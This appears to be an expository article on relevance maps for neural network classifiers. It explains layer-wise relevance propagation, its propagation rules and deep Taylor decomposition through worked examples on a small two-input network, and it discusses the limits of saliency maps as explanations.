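# Relevance Maps for Neural Network Classifiers and the Limits of Saliency as Explanation

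## What a relevance map claims to show

A relevance map gives each input feature of a neural network a number that is meant to measure how much the feature contributed to one of the network's outputs. In an image classifier the features are pixels, so the map has the same shape as the image, and people usually view it as a coloured overlay. In a text classifier the features are words. Relevance maps are also called saliency maps, heatmaps or attribution maps, and an attribution method is any procedure that produces one from a network, an input and a chosen output. Dozens of these methods exist. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes their common task as distributing credit or blame for a single prediction among the input features.

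### Inside a classifier

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a score for each category on a fixed list. A neural network computes these scores in layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives from the layer below by its weights, adds up the products, usually adds a constant (the offset, or bias), and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. Training adjusts the weights and offsets over many labelled examples until the right category tends to get the highest score, and they stay fixed afterward.

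A toy case, the two-input network, is small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, two hidden neurons, one output and no offsets:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(3·x1 − x2), f = 2·h1 − h2

For the input x = (1, 2), the first neuron receives 1 + 2 = 3 and passes on 3. The second receives 3·1 − 2 = 1 and passes on 1. The output is 2·3 − 1 = 5. An attribution method applied to this network must determine how much of the 5 to attribute to x1 and how much to x2.

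A logit is a classifier's raw score for one class, before the network converts its scores into probabilities. The usual conversion, softmax, raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so every probability depends on every logit. If a picture gets logits of 5 for "boat", 2 for "car" and 0 for "horse", softmax gives "boat" a probability of about 95%. If the "car" logit drops to 0 and "boat" stays at 5, the probability of "boat" rises to about 99%. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, preferred raw scores for this reason when they generated pictures typical of a class, and they used the same scores for their saliency maps. Sarpong and Commey likewise take the logit as the quantity to explain.

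### A map for one image

In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits on a grid of 28 × 28 pixels, so each of their maps consists of 784 numbers. They computed the maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score backwards through the layers. Positive relevance represents evidence for the chosen class and is commonly shown in red on heatmaps, while negative relevance represents evidence against it and is commonly shown in blue.

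For one of their images, a 4, the map for the score "4" shows strong positive relevance on the blank area at the top of the digit. In the map for the score "9" on the same image, that area is negative, because a stroke there would close the loop and make a 9. For an image of a 3, the middle horizontal stroke counts in favour of both "3" and "8", while the missing connections on the left count for "3" and against "8". A map therefore depends on both the image and the chosen output. A pixel can also be relevant because it is empty, so it is risky to judge a map by how neatly it outlines the object.

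### What people use the maps for

Bach and colleagues intended the heatmap for a human expert, who would check whether a decision rested on sensible grounds. The best-known success of this kind exposed a shortcut, a feature that happens to accompany the right answer in the training data but fails elsewhere. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined an older type of image classifier, not a neural network, that scored very well on a standard photograph collection. For some horse pictures, the relevance was concentrated in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag naming their source. Cutting out the tag significantly weakened the classifier's evidence for "horse", and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse".

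The researchers used the maps to find the corner, but only the cutting and pasting showed that the classifier relied on the tag. Inspecting maps by eye can also miss shortcuts. A neural network trained on the same pictures used the artificial padding at the borders of aeroplane pictures as a shortcut, and Lapuschkin and colleagues noticed this only after a program had sorted many maps into clusters.

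Researchers call such behaviour a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its questioner. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) used LRP-based explanations to find the same effect in models trained without labels. It warned that a shortcut in a medical foundation model (a large model whose learned representations many other models reuse) could spread to many of the diagnostic tasks built on it. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) still treats attribution scores as a main tool for finding such shortcuts, which it describes as common in safety-critical medical tasks.

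Scientists also use the maps to learn about their subject from a model that predicts it well. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) explained predictions of whether a chemical compound causes mutations, to help chemists choose how to modify a drug candidate. Their explanations matched what chemists knew about toxic groups of atoms. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) reports that attributions for models of gene activity in individual cells revealed which marker genes, and which possible shortcuts, supported a prediction. It also reports that the biological conclusions depended on appropriate references, baselines and controls, and that known marker genes provide only a partial check.

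A chemist deciding which part of a molecule to alter wants to know how a change would affect the prediction, while someone asking why a photograph was classified as "horse" wants a different number, the amount that the pixels in the photograph contributed to the score.

### Sensitivity and contribution

The chemist needs the sensitivity, which the gradient measures. The gradient's component for each feature is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. If raising x1 by 0.01 raises the output by 0.03, the component for x1 is 3. The other number, contribution, is the share of the output score credited to the feature's current value.

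In a linear model, f = w1·x1 + w2·x2, the gradient is the pair of weights (w1, w2), whatever the input. The contributions are the products w1·x1 and w2·x2. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference between gradient and contribution with a model that predicts an investor's capital in ten years, C = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2. The investor puts $100,000 into the first investment and $1,000 into the second.

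| | First investment | Second investment |
|---|---|---|
| Amount invested | $100,000 | $1,000 |
| Sensitivity (weight) | 1.05 | 10 |
| Contribution (weight × amount) | $105,000 | $10,000 |

The two investments rank in opposite order by sensitivity and by contribution, and both rankings are correct. The second investment matters almost ten times as much by sensitivity, so an investor with a spare dollar should put it there. The first matters more than ten times as much by contribution, since it accounts for $105,000 of the final $115,000.

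The first maps measured sensitivity. Baehrens and colleagues took the gradient of the predicted probability at a single input. The sign of each component shows whether the prediction rises or falls as that feature increases, and the size shows how strong the effect is. They wanted to explain individual cases because averages over a data set can hide opposite reasons. In their iris example, one species differs from *Iris versicolor* by its smaller petals and another by its larger ones.

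Simonyan and colleagues brought the idea to deep image networks. They started from the linear model, where a large weight marks an important pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image, and the weights of that function are the gradient. Their map shows the size of the gradient at each pixel, ignoring its sign, and needs only one backward pass. They expected the pixels with the largest gradients to lie on the object, and a contest for locating objects gave this some support. They entered a procedure built on the maps, which got 46.4% of the images wrong, against 29.9% for the winner, although the network had been trained without any object locations.

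Bach and colleagues objected that the gradient at an input has no direct relationship to the score at that input, because a function can be steep where its value is small and flat where its value is large. They wanted to measure each pixel's contribution to the score instead. Their method, pixel-wise decomposition, approximates the score as a sum of one term per pixel, f(x) ≈ R1 + R2 + … . The terms are meant to account for the distance between the score and zero, where the classifier is undecided. In *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) write that sensitivity concerns "what makes this image more/less a car?" and decomposition concerns "what makes this image a car?"

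Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016) compared a sensitivity map with an LRP map in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, using a street picture that a network had classified as "scooter". The sensitivity map was noisy and highlighted parts of the empty street, while the LRP map stayed on scooter-like structures. They interpret the street pixels as sensitive because putting something like a motorbike there would raise the score. This goes somewhat beyond what the gradient measures, which is the effect of tiny changes, since adding a motorbike is a large change. Still, a large gradient on a pixel does not make the pixel part of the evidence for "scooter".

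### Where the agreement ends

Hardly anyone disputes that w·x is the right contribution for the linear model, because quite different procedures all arrive at it. Setting the second investment to zero lowers the final capital by exactly $10,000, no matter how much is in the first. Setting both to zero lowers it by the sum of the two products. Ancona and colleagues compared five attribution methods, including a version of LRP and the removal of one feature at a time, and proved that all five give the same result when the model behaves linearly.

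Even here the answer depends on two conditions. The first is that the model has no offset. If the bank adds a flat bonus of $5,000, there is no obvious reason to credit it to either investment. In the linear case, Bach and colleagues divide the offset equally among all features, which gives the correct total but is otherwise a convention. The second condition is that zero is the right point of comparison. If we instead compare against an investor who put $95,000 into the first investment and nothing into the second, the contributions become 1.05 × $5,000 = $5,250 and $10,000, and the ranking flips.

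Unlike zero money, a pixel value of zero has no natural meaning, because the programmer chooses which shade to code as 0. For the networks behind the maps of the 4 and the 3, Bach and colleagues coded white as −1 and black as 1 so that both could serve as evidence. If they had coded white as 0, the product w·x would have been zero for every blank pixel, and the empty top of the 4 could not have received any relevance from it.

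The two-input network has no offsets, and zero can serve as its reference, so any problem there comes from the ReLUs. At x = (1, 2) both hidden neurons are above zero, so near that point the network equals the linear function 2·(x1 + x2) − (3·x1 − x2) = −x1 + 3·x2, whose gradient is (−1, 3). Multiplying the gradient by the input gives −1 for x1 and 6 for x2, which add up to the score of 5. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) states the general result that in any ReLU network without offsets, the products of gradient and input add up to the output.

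So far this looks like the linear case. But the formula −x1 + 3·x2 holds only while both neurons stay above zero. Set x1 to 0 and keep x2 at 2. The second neuron now receives −2 and outputs 0, the first outputs 2, and the score is 4. Removing x1 has lowered the score by 1, whereas a contribution of −1 would lead one to expect a rise to 6. As x1 grows from 0 to 2/3, the score climbs from 4 to 5⅓; then the second neuron switches on, and the score falls back to 5 by the time x1 reaches 1. One method credits x1 with +1 and another with −1, and each has computed its own quantity correctly. In the linear model these quantities were equal, so nobody had to choose between them. (Whether either of them says what caused the score is a further question.)

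In a network with hidden layers, a method must also choose how to combine the routes from a feature to the output. In the two-input network, x1 adds 2 to the score through h1 and subtracts 3 through h2. A method can let these cancel into −1, or it can treat supporting and opposing routes differently as it works back from the output. A network with many layers has an enormous number of these routes, and whether a route is open depends on the values of the other features. Ancona and colleagues point out that, in general, one number per feature is too little to record how features act in combination. They proved that none of their five methods can predict the effect of zeroing every possible group of features unless the model behaves linearly.

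Offsets make matters worse, because a network can have one at every neuron. Adding an offset of 1 inside h2 of the two-input network gives h2 = ReLU(3·x1 − x2 + 1). At (1, 2) the score drops to 4, but the gradient is still (−1, 3) and the products still add up to 5. The missing −1 comes from the offset and can't be assigned to any pixel or word. Srinivas and Fleuret turned this observation into an impossibility result for functions made of linear pieces, which include all ReLU networks. In general, a map cannot both depend only on the local linear function, as a gradient does, and allow the exact score to be recovered from the map and the input. This is because a linear function of D features has D weights and one offset, while a map has only D numbers. Without offsets the gradient meets both conditions, as it does in the original two-input network.

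In practice, the methods disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means that the methods rank the features in the same order. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* gives the example of a photograph of a dog beside a book, which a standard network classified as "greyhound" with a probability of 35%. The gradient map highlights the dog and some areas around the book. Grad-CAM, which uses coarser regions from a late layer, highlights only the area of the book. The chapter points out that no ground truth can settle such a case. Grad-CAM may be wrong, or the network may really have used the book.

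## Dividing the score backwards through the layers

LRP extends the linear model's products of weight and input to deep networks by working on one neuron at a time, since a single neuron is linear apart from its ReLU. It divides the score among the neurons just below the output, then divides each neuron's share among the neurons one layer down, and so on until it reaches the pixels.

### The procedure

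The relevance of the output neuron for the chosen class is its logit, and every other output neuron gets a relevance of zero. Each neuron j then sends an amount of relevance, the message R(i←j), to every neuron i that feeds into it. Bach and colleagues impose two conditions on these messages:

- The messages that a neuron sends add up to its own relevance: Σᵢ R(i←j) = Rⱼ.
- A neuron's relevance is the sum of the messages it receives: Rᵢ = Σⱼ R(i←j).

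Together they imply the conservation equation, which gives every layer the same total:

f(x) = … = Σⱼ Rⱼ (layer l + 1) = Σᵢ Rᵢ (layer l) = … = Σₚ Rₚ (pixels)

Bach and colleagues define LRP by the conditions alone, and these do not fix the size of an individual message. Any formula for the messages that meets the conditions is allowed, and is called a propagation rule. Bach and colleagues note that different rules can give different maps.

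The simplest rule, now usually called LRP-0, divides a neuron's relevance in proportion to what each input contributed to its sum. Write xᵢ for the value of input i, wᵢⱼ for the weight that connects it to neuron j, zᵢⱼ = xᵢ·wᵢⱼ for its contribution, and zⱼ for the sum of all contributions plus any offset. Then

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

In the two-input network at x = (1, 2), the output neuron starts with a relevance of 5. The first hidden neuron, h1, contributed 2·3 = 6 to that score and the second, h2, contributed −1, so h1 gets 6/5 of the relevance, which is 6, and h2 gets −1/5, which is −1. h1 received 1 from x1 and 2 from x2, so its relevance of 6 splits into 2 for x1 and 4 for x2.

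The other hidden neuron, h2, received 3 from x1 and −2 from x2, a sum of 1, so the shares are 300% and −200%. Applied to a relevance of −1, they give −3 to x1 and +2 to x2. Because h2 lowers the score, x1 gets negative relevance for activating it and x2 gets positive relevance for reducing its activation. In total, x1 gets 2 − 3 = −1 and x2 gets 4 + 2 = 6. The map is (−1, 6), which adds up to 5.

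### Why LRP-0 is gradient times input

The gradient multiplied by the input gave (−1, 6) for this network as well. In *Not Just A Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) proved that the two methods always agree when all nonlinearities are ReLUs and the denominators include the offsets. They traced relevance down two layers and showed that a factor cancels.

Suppose that the relevance of each neuron j in some layer is its output aⱼ times a number cⱼ. This holds at the top, where the relevance is the score itself and c = 1. For an active ReLU neuron, the output aⱼ equals the sum zⱼ, so the aⱼ in the relevance cancels the zⱼ in the denominator:

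Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢ·wᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · aⱼ·cⱼ = xᵢ · Σⱼ wᵢⱼ·cⱼ

Relevance in the lower layer therefore has the same form, an output times a number, and the new number is Σⱼ wᵢⱼ·cⱼ over the active neurons. The chain rule computes a gradient the same way. An inactive neuron has an output of zero and gets no relevance, and the gradient doesn't pass through it either. In the two-input network, c is 2 for h1 and −1 for h2, so the new number is 1·2 + 3·(−1) = −1 for x1 and 1·2 + (−1)·(−1) = 3 for x2.

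On the most common kind of network, LRP's basic rule computes the local slope and multiplies it by the input, which makes the method somewhat less novel than it appeared. Bach and colleagues had presented LRP as different from derivatives, and in general it is, since its conditions don't mention derivatives and a rule can work for functions that have none.

Ancona and colleagues proved that with other nonlinearities, the rule amounts to a gradient in which the ratio of output to input, f(z)/z, replaces the slope f′(z) at each nonlinearity. For a ReLU the two are the same. For tanh, an S-shaped function through the origin, the ratio is the average slope between 0 and z, which is still reasonable. The sigmoid is also S-shaped but equals 0.5 at zero, so at z = 0.01 the ratio is about 50, while the slope is 0.25. They found that attributions in sigmoid networks concentrated on a few features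 and stopped being meaningful, and they suspect that these huge ratios are why.

A different problem arises when h2 has an offset of 1: the relevances LRP-0 assigns to the inputs do not sum to the score of 4, just as with gradient times input. The neuron h2 now has a relevance of −2. Its inputs contributed 3 and −2 and its offset contributed 1, so LRP-0 sends −3 to x1 and +2 to x2, and the missing −1 stays with the offset. In general, the offset absorbs the fraction bⱼ/zⱼ of a neuron's relevance.

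Bach and colleagues suggest redistributing this remainder over the inputs if necessary. Sharing it equally turns the map into (−1.5, 5.5). Another repair is to leave the offset out of the denominator, which changes the shares inside h2 to 3/1 and −2/1 and the map to (−4, 8). Both repairs restore the total of 4, but the resulting maps no longer equal gradient times input, and the relevance of x1 differs between them by a factor of almost three.

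### Rules for noise and for opposing evidence

LRP-0 shares a practical weakness with the gradient. In deep networks, the gradient fluctuates erratically between nearly identical inputs, an effect known as gradient shattering, and the maps look like noise. Several other rules try to reduce this effect.

**The epsilon rule** adds a small constant to the denominator, with the sign of zⱼ:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε·sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ

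Bach and colleagues introduced the constant because shares such as 300% and −200% grow without limit as a neuron's positive and negative inputs get closer to cancelling. This is less of a problem in a ReLU network, where a neuron with a tiny sum also has a tiny output and hence, under LRP-0, little relevance to divide. There, the constant mainly reduces the relevance passed back through neurons whose inputs nearly cancel.

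With ε = 1, the output neuron of the two-input network passes on 5 to h1 and −0.83 to h2. The first hidden neuron then passes on three quarters of its relevance (its sum of 3 over 3 + 1), and the second passes on half (1 over 1 + 1). The input x1 gets 1.25 − 1.25 = 0 and x2 gets 2.5 + 0.83 = 3.33. A third of the score is lost, and the relevance of x1 changes from negative to zero.

The loss is uneven, so rescaling the map can't undo it. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026) sorts the rules by how much of a neuron's relevance they pass on. Most pass on exactly the amount the neuron has, and some pass on a fixed multiple that is the same for every neuron, but the epsilon rule does neither.

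**The alpha-beta rule** handles positive and negative contributions separately. In the notation that most later papers use,

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (α · zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁺ − β · zᵢⱼ⁻ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁻) · Rⱼ, with α − β = 1

where ⁺ keeps only the positive values and ⁻ only the negative ones. (The 2015 paper writes β with the opposite sign, so that α + β = 1.) With α = 2 and β = 1, a neuron with a relevance of 1 sends +2 to the inputs that pushed it up and −1 to those that pushed it down, however strong the two sides were. Samek and colleagues recommend this setting for sharp heatmaps that still show contradicting evidence.

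The formula conserves relevance only at neurons that have both positive and negative inputs. In the two-input network, h1 has no negative input, so no negative share would offset the doubled positive share. A program needs a special case for such neurons.

Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the z+ rule, which ignores negative contributions. Neuron h1 now gets the whole 5, and h2 gets nothing because it lowered the score. Neuron h1 splits its 5 in the ratio of its inputs, 1 to 2, so the map is (1.67, 3.33). The proportions would be the same if h2 did not exist.

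**The gamma rule** strengthens the positive weights by an adjustable factor instead of dropping the negative ones:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ xᵢ·(wᵢⱼ + γ·wᵢⱼ⁺) / Σₖ xₖ·(wₖⱼ + γ·wₖⱼ⁺) · Rⱼ

At γ = 0 this rule is LRP-0. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan, 2025) restates the known result that the rule approaches the z+ rule as γ grows. In the two-input network, the relevance of x1 has to change sign between these extremes, and it does so at γ = 1/6 if both layers use the rule. *Tutorial* (Montavon, 2016), a guide to programming LRP, uses a value below 1/6 in one layer of a digit network (γ = 0.1) and a value above it in several layers of a photograph network (γ = 0.25).

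| Rule, used in both layers | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | −1 | 6 | 5 |
| Epsilon rule, ε = 1 | 0 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Gamma rule, γ = 0.1 | −0.30 | 5.30 | 5 |
| Gamma rule, γ = 0.25 | 0.27 | 4.73 | 5 |
| Alpha-beta rule, α = 2, β = 1 (h1 divided in proportion) | −6.67 | 11.67 | 5 |
| z+ rule (α = 1, β = 0) | 1.67 | 3.33 | 5 |

All of these maps explain the same output of the same network. Five of them conserve the score exactly, but x1 is evidence for the output in some of those five and evidence against it in others.

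### How little conservation settles

Conservation gives only one equation for the 784 unknowns in a digit map, so 783 remain free. In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) call a map conservative if it adds up to the score, positive if it has no negative values, and consistent if it is both. They illustrate the remaining freedom with two deliberately absurd methods that are both consistent. One spreads the score evenly over all pixels, whatever the picture shows, and the other puts the whole score on the first pixel and zero everywhere else. For the two-input network, the maps would be (2.5, 2.5) and (5, 0).

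The stricter condition, which applies to every neuron, does not rule such methods out. If each neuron of the two-input network divides its relevance equally among its inputs, every message condition holds and the result is again (2.5, 2.5). The conditions also hold if each neuron sends all its relevance to its first input, which gives (5, 0).

Bach and colleagues recognized this gap and gave their own counterexample, which divides a linear model's score in proportion to the absolute size of each term. At the output of the two-input network, where the terms are 6 and −1, this would give h1 a relevance of 4.29 and h2 a relevance of 0.71. The total is right, but h2 receives positive relevance even though it lowered the score. They considered also requiring that, when a neuron's relevance and its sum are both positive, an input with a larger positive contribution receive at least as much relevance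 as one with a smaller positive contribution. This rules out giving everything to the first input of h1, since x2 contributed more. Equal division still meets the requirement because it never gives the larger contributor less. LRP-0 and the z+ rule meet it too, so it doesn't determine the sign of x1's relevance.

A conservative map can even credit a feature that does nothing. Sarpong and Commey point out that under certain LRP rules an input with no influence on the function may still receive relevance. A small network shows how. Let g = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1), with inputs that are never negative. Then g is simply x2, and no change to x1 matters. At (1, 2) the score is 2. The z+ rule sends all of it to the first neuron, which passes 0.67 to x1 and 1.33 to x2. LRP-0 keeps the negative route, lets the two routes cancel, and gives the correct answer (0, 2). (LRP-0 is not safe in general, as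 the sigmoid case shows.)

So the fact that the relevances add up to the score is only a weak reason to choose a method. This requirement excludes some maps, such as one that gives pixels large positive relevances, with no negative ones to offset them, when the score is close to zero. It also gives the relevances a unit, since a relevance of 2 is part of a score of 5 in a way that a gradient of 2 isn't. The rule for dividing the score determines the rest of the map. Montavon and colleagues accept this. In their view, nobody can list all the properties that make a heatmap meaningful, so the choice of algorithm has to supply the missing ones implicitly. The case for the map therefore depends on the evidence for the algorithm, which in 2015 was mostly experimental.

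### What the first experiments showed

Bach and colleagues tried LRP on two kinds of classifier. One was the bag-of-words model, an older design that describes an image by how often certain small patterns occur in it. They trained such a model to recognise whether an image tile contained a polygon, with circles as distractors. The heatmaps were positive around polygons, weakly negative around circles and close to zero elsewhere, although nobody had told the model where any shape was. (This model's top layer needed an approximation by a Taylor expansion, with LRP below it.)

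On photographs from the Pascal VOC 2009 collection, maps for a similar model suggested that it relied on some undesirable cues. Blue sky seemed to count as evidence for "aeroplane", and wood and plaster with a fur-like texture for "cat".

The most thorough tests used handwritten digits. A network with two hidden layers of 400 neurons classified 98.25% of the test images correctly, and a larger one with three hidden layers of 1,296 neurons reached 99.2%. The maps were similar whether the larger network used ReLUs or tanh.

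To check the maps against the network's behaviour, Bach and colleagues then flipped pixels between black and white in order of their relevance under the basic rule. Flipping the most relevant pixels first made the score for the true digit fall quickly, and the threes turned into eights. Flipping pixels with relevance near zero lowered the score much more slowly. They also computed maps for a wrong class and flipped the pixels with the most negative relevance. After some of these flips, the network classified threes as eights. This worked less well for turning fours into nines. The score for "9" rose only moderately, and the edited digits looked like a noisy blob on a stick.

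This is evidence that the maps track something the network uses, rather than just looking right to a human. The evidence is narrow, though, because digit pixels are almost all black or white, so a flipped pixel is still an ordinary pixel. Bach and colleagues mention that photographs have no such natural replacement, since a grey box may hide a flower but won't hide a grey road.

Bach and colleagues judged the maps for photographs by eye. They used a trained network for 1,000 categories from the Caffe software package, without retraining it. A rooster's comb, the red spots of a black widow spider and a tabby cat's fur all got high relevance. So did the road under the cat, which had a similar colour and texture to the fur. The busy wallpaper behind a table lamp got little relevance, which suggests that the method does more than trace edges. The maps for two pictures of toilet paper were uninformative.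 The network's scores for that class were low, and the researchers had expected poor maps for poorly recognised classes.

The same pictures also showed that the maps depend strongly on the rule. With ε = 0.01 they had the finest grain and the most negative relevance, and with ε = 100 they were coarser and more positive. Bach and colleagues argue that neurons whose inputs nearly cancel produce much of the negative relevance, and that a large ε suppresses these neurons most. In the two-input network, h2 is such a neuron, and ε = 1 cut its share more than h1's. Bach and colleagues call their argument qualitative and say they checked it on a small number of images.

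### Different rules for different layers

Early applications used one rule for the whole network, but practitioners now use composites, which assign rules by layer. Samek, Arras and colleagues give the reasoning for image networks in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*. Near the output, the function is simple enough for LRP-0 or the epsilon rule to follow closely. The lower part of the network has many stacked convolution layers, in which each neuron responds to a small patch of the layer below. It is hard to separate the positive and negative effects of single pixels there, and the gamma or alpha-beta rule gives a steadier map by favouring positive contributions. Some of these rules also follow from Taylor expansions at each neuron, which gives the choice of rules a partial theoretical basis.

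The lowest layer needs a rule of its own, because programs usually shift and rescale pixel values so that some are negative. A pixel's product with a positive weight can then be negative. The rule for bounded pixels uses the lowest and highest values that a pixel can take, lᵢ and uᵢ:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢ·wᵢⱼ − lᵢ·wᵢⱼ⁺ − uᵢ·wᵢⱼ⁻) / Σₖ (xₖ·wₖⱼ − lₖ·wₖⱼ⁺ − uₖ·wₖⱼ⁻) · Rⱼ

If the weight is positive, the pixel's contribution is its distance above the lowest value times the weight. If the weight is negative, the contribution is the pixel's distance below the highest value times the size of the weight, so neither can be negative. With values from −1 to 1, a pixel at −1 gets no share through a weight of 2 but contributes 4 through a weight of −2. A pixel at the bottom of its range can therefore still receive relevance for its low value. Where pixel-level detail doesn't matter, users can instead choose the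 flat rule, which divides a neuron's relevance equally among its inputs. This is one of the absurd methods from above, but it is harmless when used only near the input, where each neuron covers a small patch and equal division only blurs the map.

Montavon's tutorial gives a complete recipe for VGG-16, an image network with sixteen layers of weights. The three layers nearest the output use LRP-0. The next six use the epsilon rule, with ε set to a quarter of the typical size of the sums in that layer. The six below them use the gamma rule with γ = 0.25, and the first layer uses the rule for bounded pixels. Each layer takes four steps: compute the denominators, divide the relevances by them, send the results back through the weights, and multiply by the neurons' outputs. Computing the whole map takes about as much computation as one gradient. For a street scene with a logit of 11.0 for "castle",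 the map gives positive relevance to the castle's outline and negative relevance to a traffic sign and a roof on the left.

*Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) noted that composites had spread because their maps looked better to people, and tested whether they were better by other measures. In a picture of a dog and a cat, VGG-16 maps made with LRP-0 or the alpha-beta rule in every layer marked nearly the same areas for both animals, while composite maps separated them. Kohlbrenner and colleagues also measured what fraction of the positive relevance fell inside hand-drawn boxes around the objects, using the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and about 10,000 images from Pascal VOC 2007. By this measure, the composites located the objects better.

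That result means something only if the networks base their decisions on the objects. Bach and colleagues had refused to score digit maps this way because the blank space at the top of a 4 is good evidence but lies outside the strokes. Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested the assumption by covering either the object or its surroundings with the average colour, and found that covering the object lowered the network's score more. This supports the assumption on average, but it doesn't show how much relevance the background deserves in a particular picture. A map that wrongly moved relevance from a shortcut in the background onto the object would score higher than an accurate one.

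A composite also requires more choices, because every layer needs a rule and often a constant. Samek, Arras and colleagues say that other networks and tasks may need other combinations, and suggest searching for the best settings when there is an objective measure of quality. Zhang, Santacruz and colleagues did this for VGG-16 in *EVO-LRP* (2025). They judged that nobody had rigorously validated the usual reasons for using a given rule in a given layer. They tuned the alpha-beta rule separately for each layer on 64 images, using an evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies the settings and keeps the better ones.

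Their maps for the same network differed depending on what the search optimized. The maps covered broad regions when the goal was a stronger correlation between relevance and the change in the logits after masking features. Optimizing for relevance concentrated on few pixels instead produced sharp positive and negative lines along the edges of objects.

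## Deriving relevance from a Taylor expansion

An automatic search can tune LRP's rules to any measure of quality, but it doesn't justify dividing relevance one way rather than another. Montavon and colleagues thought the choice among the rules had been mainly heuristic, and they tried to justify it using the Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a chosen point by its value and slopes there. They derived several of the rules this way and called the method deep Taylor decomposition.

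Montavon and colleagues test whether a map is correct by checking that it is consistent, meaning both conservative and positive for every input. They apply this test to a score f that is never negative, where zero means that the object is absent. When the score is zero, a consistent map must be empty; it can't contain positive and negative relevance that cancel. They state that this requires assuming the model has no contradictory evidence, so no pixel counts against the object. The LRP-0 map of the two-input network, (−1, 6), is conservative but fails the test because it contains a negative value.

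### Expanding the whole function

The simplest version treats the network as one function and ignores its layers. It expands f around a root point x̃, an input at which f(x̃) = 0:

f(x) = 0 + Σₚ (∂f/∂xₚ at x̃) · (xₚ − x̃ₚ) + ε

Each term of the sum is the relevance of one pixel. The remainder ε contains the higher-order terms, most of which involve several pixels at once, and the method does not distribute them among the pixels. In Montavon and colleagues' illustration, the root for a photograph of a building is the same photograph with the building blurred. The difference between the two pictures contains only the building, and the slopes measure how strongly the "building" score responds to each pixel.

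A good root lacks whatever makes the score positive but otherwise differs from x as little as possible, which suggests choosing the root nearest to x. If f is smooth, its gradient at that root points in the same direction as x − x̃, so every term is positive. Conservation can still fail because of the remainder ε.

In the two-input network, the nearest root to (1, 2) is (1.5, 0.5). The slopes there are −1 and 3 and the differences are −0.5 and 1.5, so the relevances are 0.5 and 4.5. The origin is also a root. Expanding there, with the slopes that hold on the side of (1, 2), gives relevances of −1 and 6, which is the same as the LRP-0 map. The sign of x1's relevance therefore depends on which root is used.

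For a large network, finding the nearest root takes many evaluations of the network and may fail, because the search problem is generally not convex. A worse difficulty, which Montavon and colleagues note in the published version of the paper, is that the nearest root in a deep network often differs imperceptibly from the original picture, so the difference x − x̃ shows nothing a person could interpret. Sensitivity maps are an extreme case of the same problem. Expanding at a point a tiny step downhill from x gives relevances proportional to the squared slopes, but almost the whole score stays in the constant term f(x̃), which is not assigned to any pixel.

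### One root for each neuron

Deep Taylor decomposition replaces this difficult expansion with a simpler one for each neuron. It treats each neuron's relevance as a function of the layer below, expands that function around a root, and passes the resulting terms down.

Montavon and colleagues start with a network that adds up the outputs of a single hidden layer of ReLU neurons. They require every offset bⱼ to be zero or negative, so that a blank input gives a score of zero. ReLU outputs can't be negative, so their sum is zero only when all of them are zero. Expanding the network's output around this point, its only admissible root, gives each hidden neuron a relevance equal to its activation. They then expand each hidden neuron, max(0, Σᵢ xᵢ·wᵢⱼ + bⱼ), around a root of its own.

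To find one, start at x and move in some direction v until the neuron reaches zero. The slopes are the neuron's weights, and a little algebra gives one formula for every direction:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (vᵢ·wᵢⱼ / Σₖ vₖ·wₖⱼ) · Rⱼ

The direction v can differ from neuron to neuron. Several rules, including some from LRP, come from particular choices of v. The second hidden neuron of the two-input network, ReLU(3·x1 − x2), is enough to compare these rules. At (1, 2) its value is 1, and its roots lie on the line x2 = 3·x1.

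The shortest path to that line runs parallel to the weight vector v = (3, −1) and ends at (0.7, 2.1), where x1 is 0.3 lower and x2 is 0.1 higher. Subtracting this point from the input and multiplying each difference by its weight gives relevances of 0.9 and 0.1. This is the w² rule, which divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights, here 9 to 1. The input x2 gets positive relevance even though it inhibits the neuron, because the rule compares the input with a point where x2 is higher and inhibits the neuron more. The shares are the same for every input that activates the neuron, so the map depends on the picture only through the relevances passed down from the layer above.

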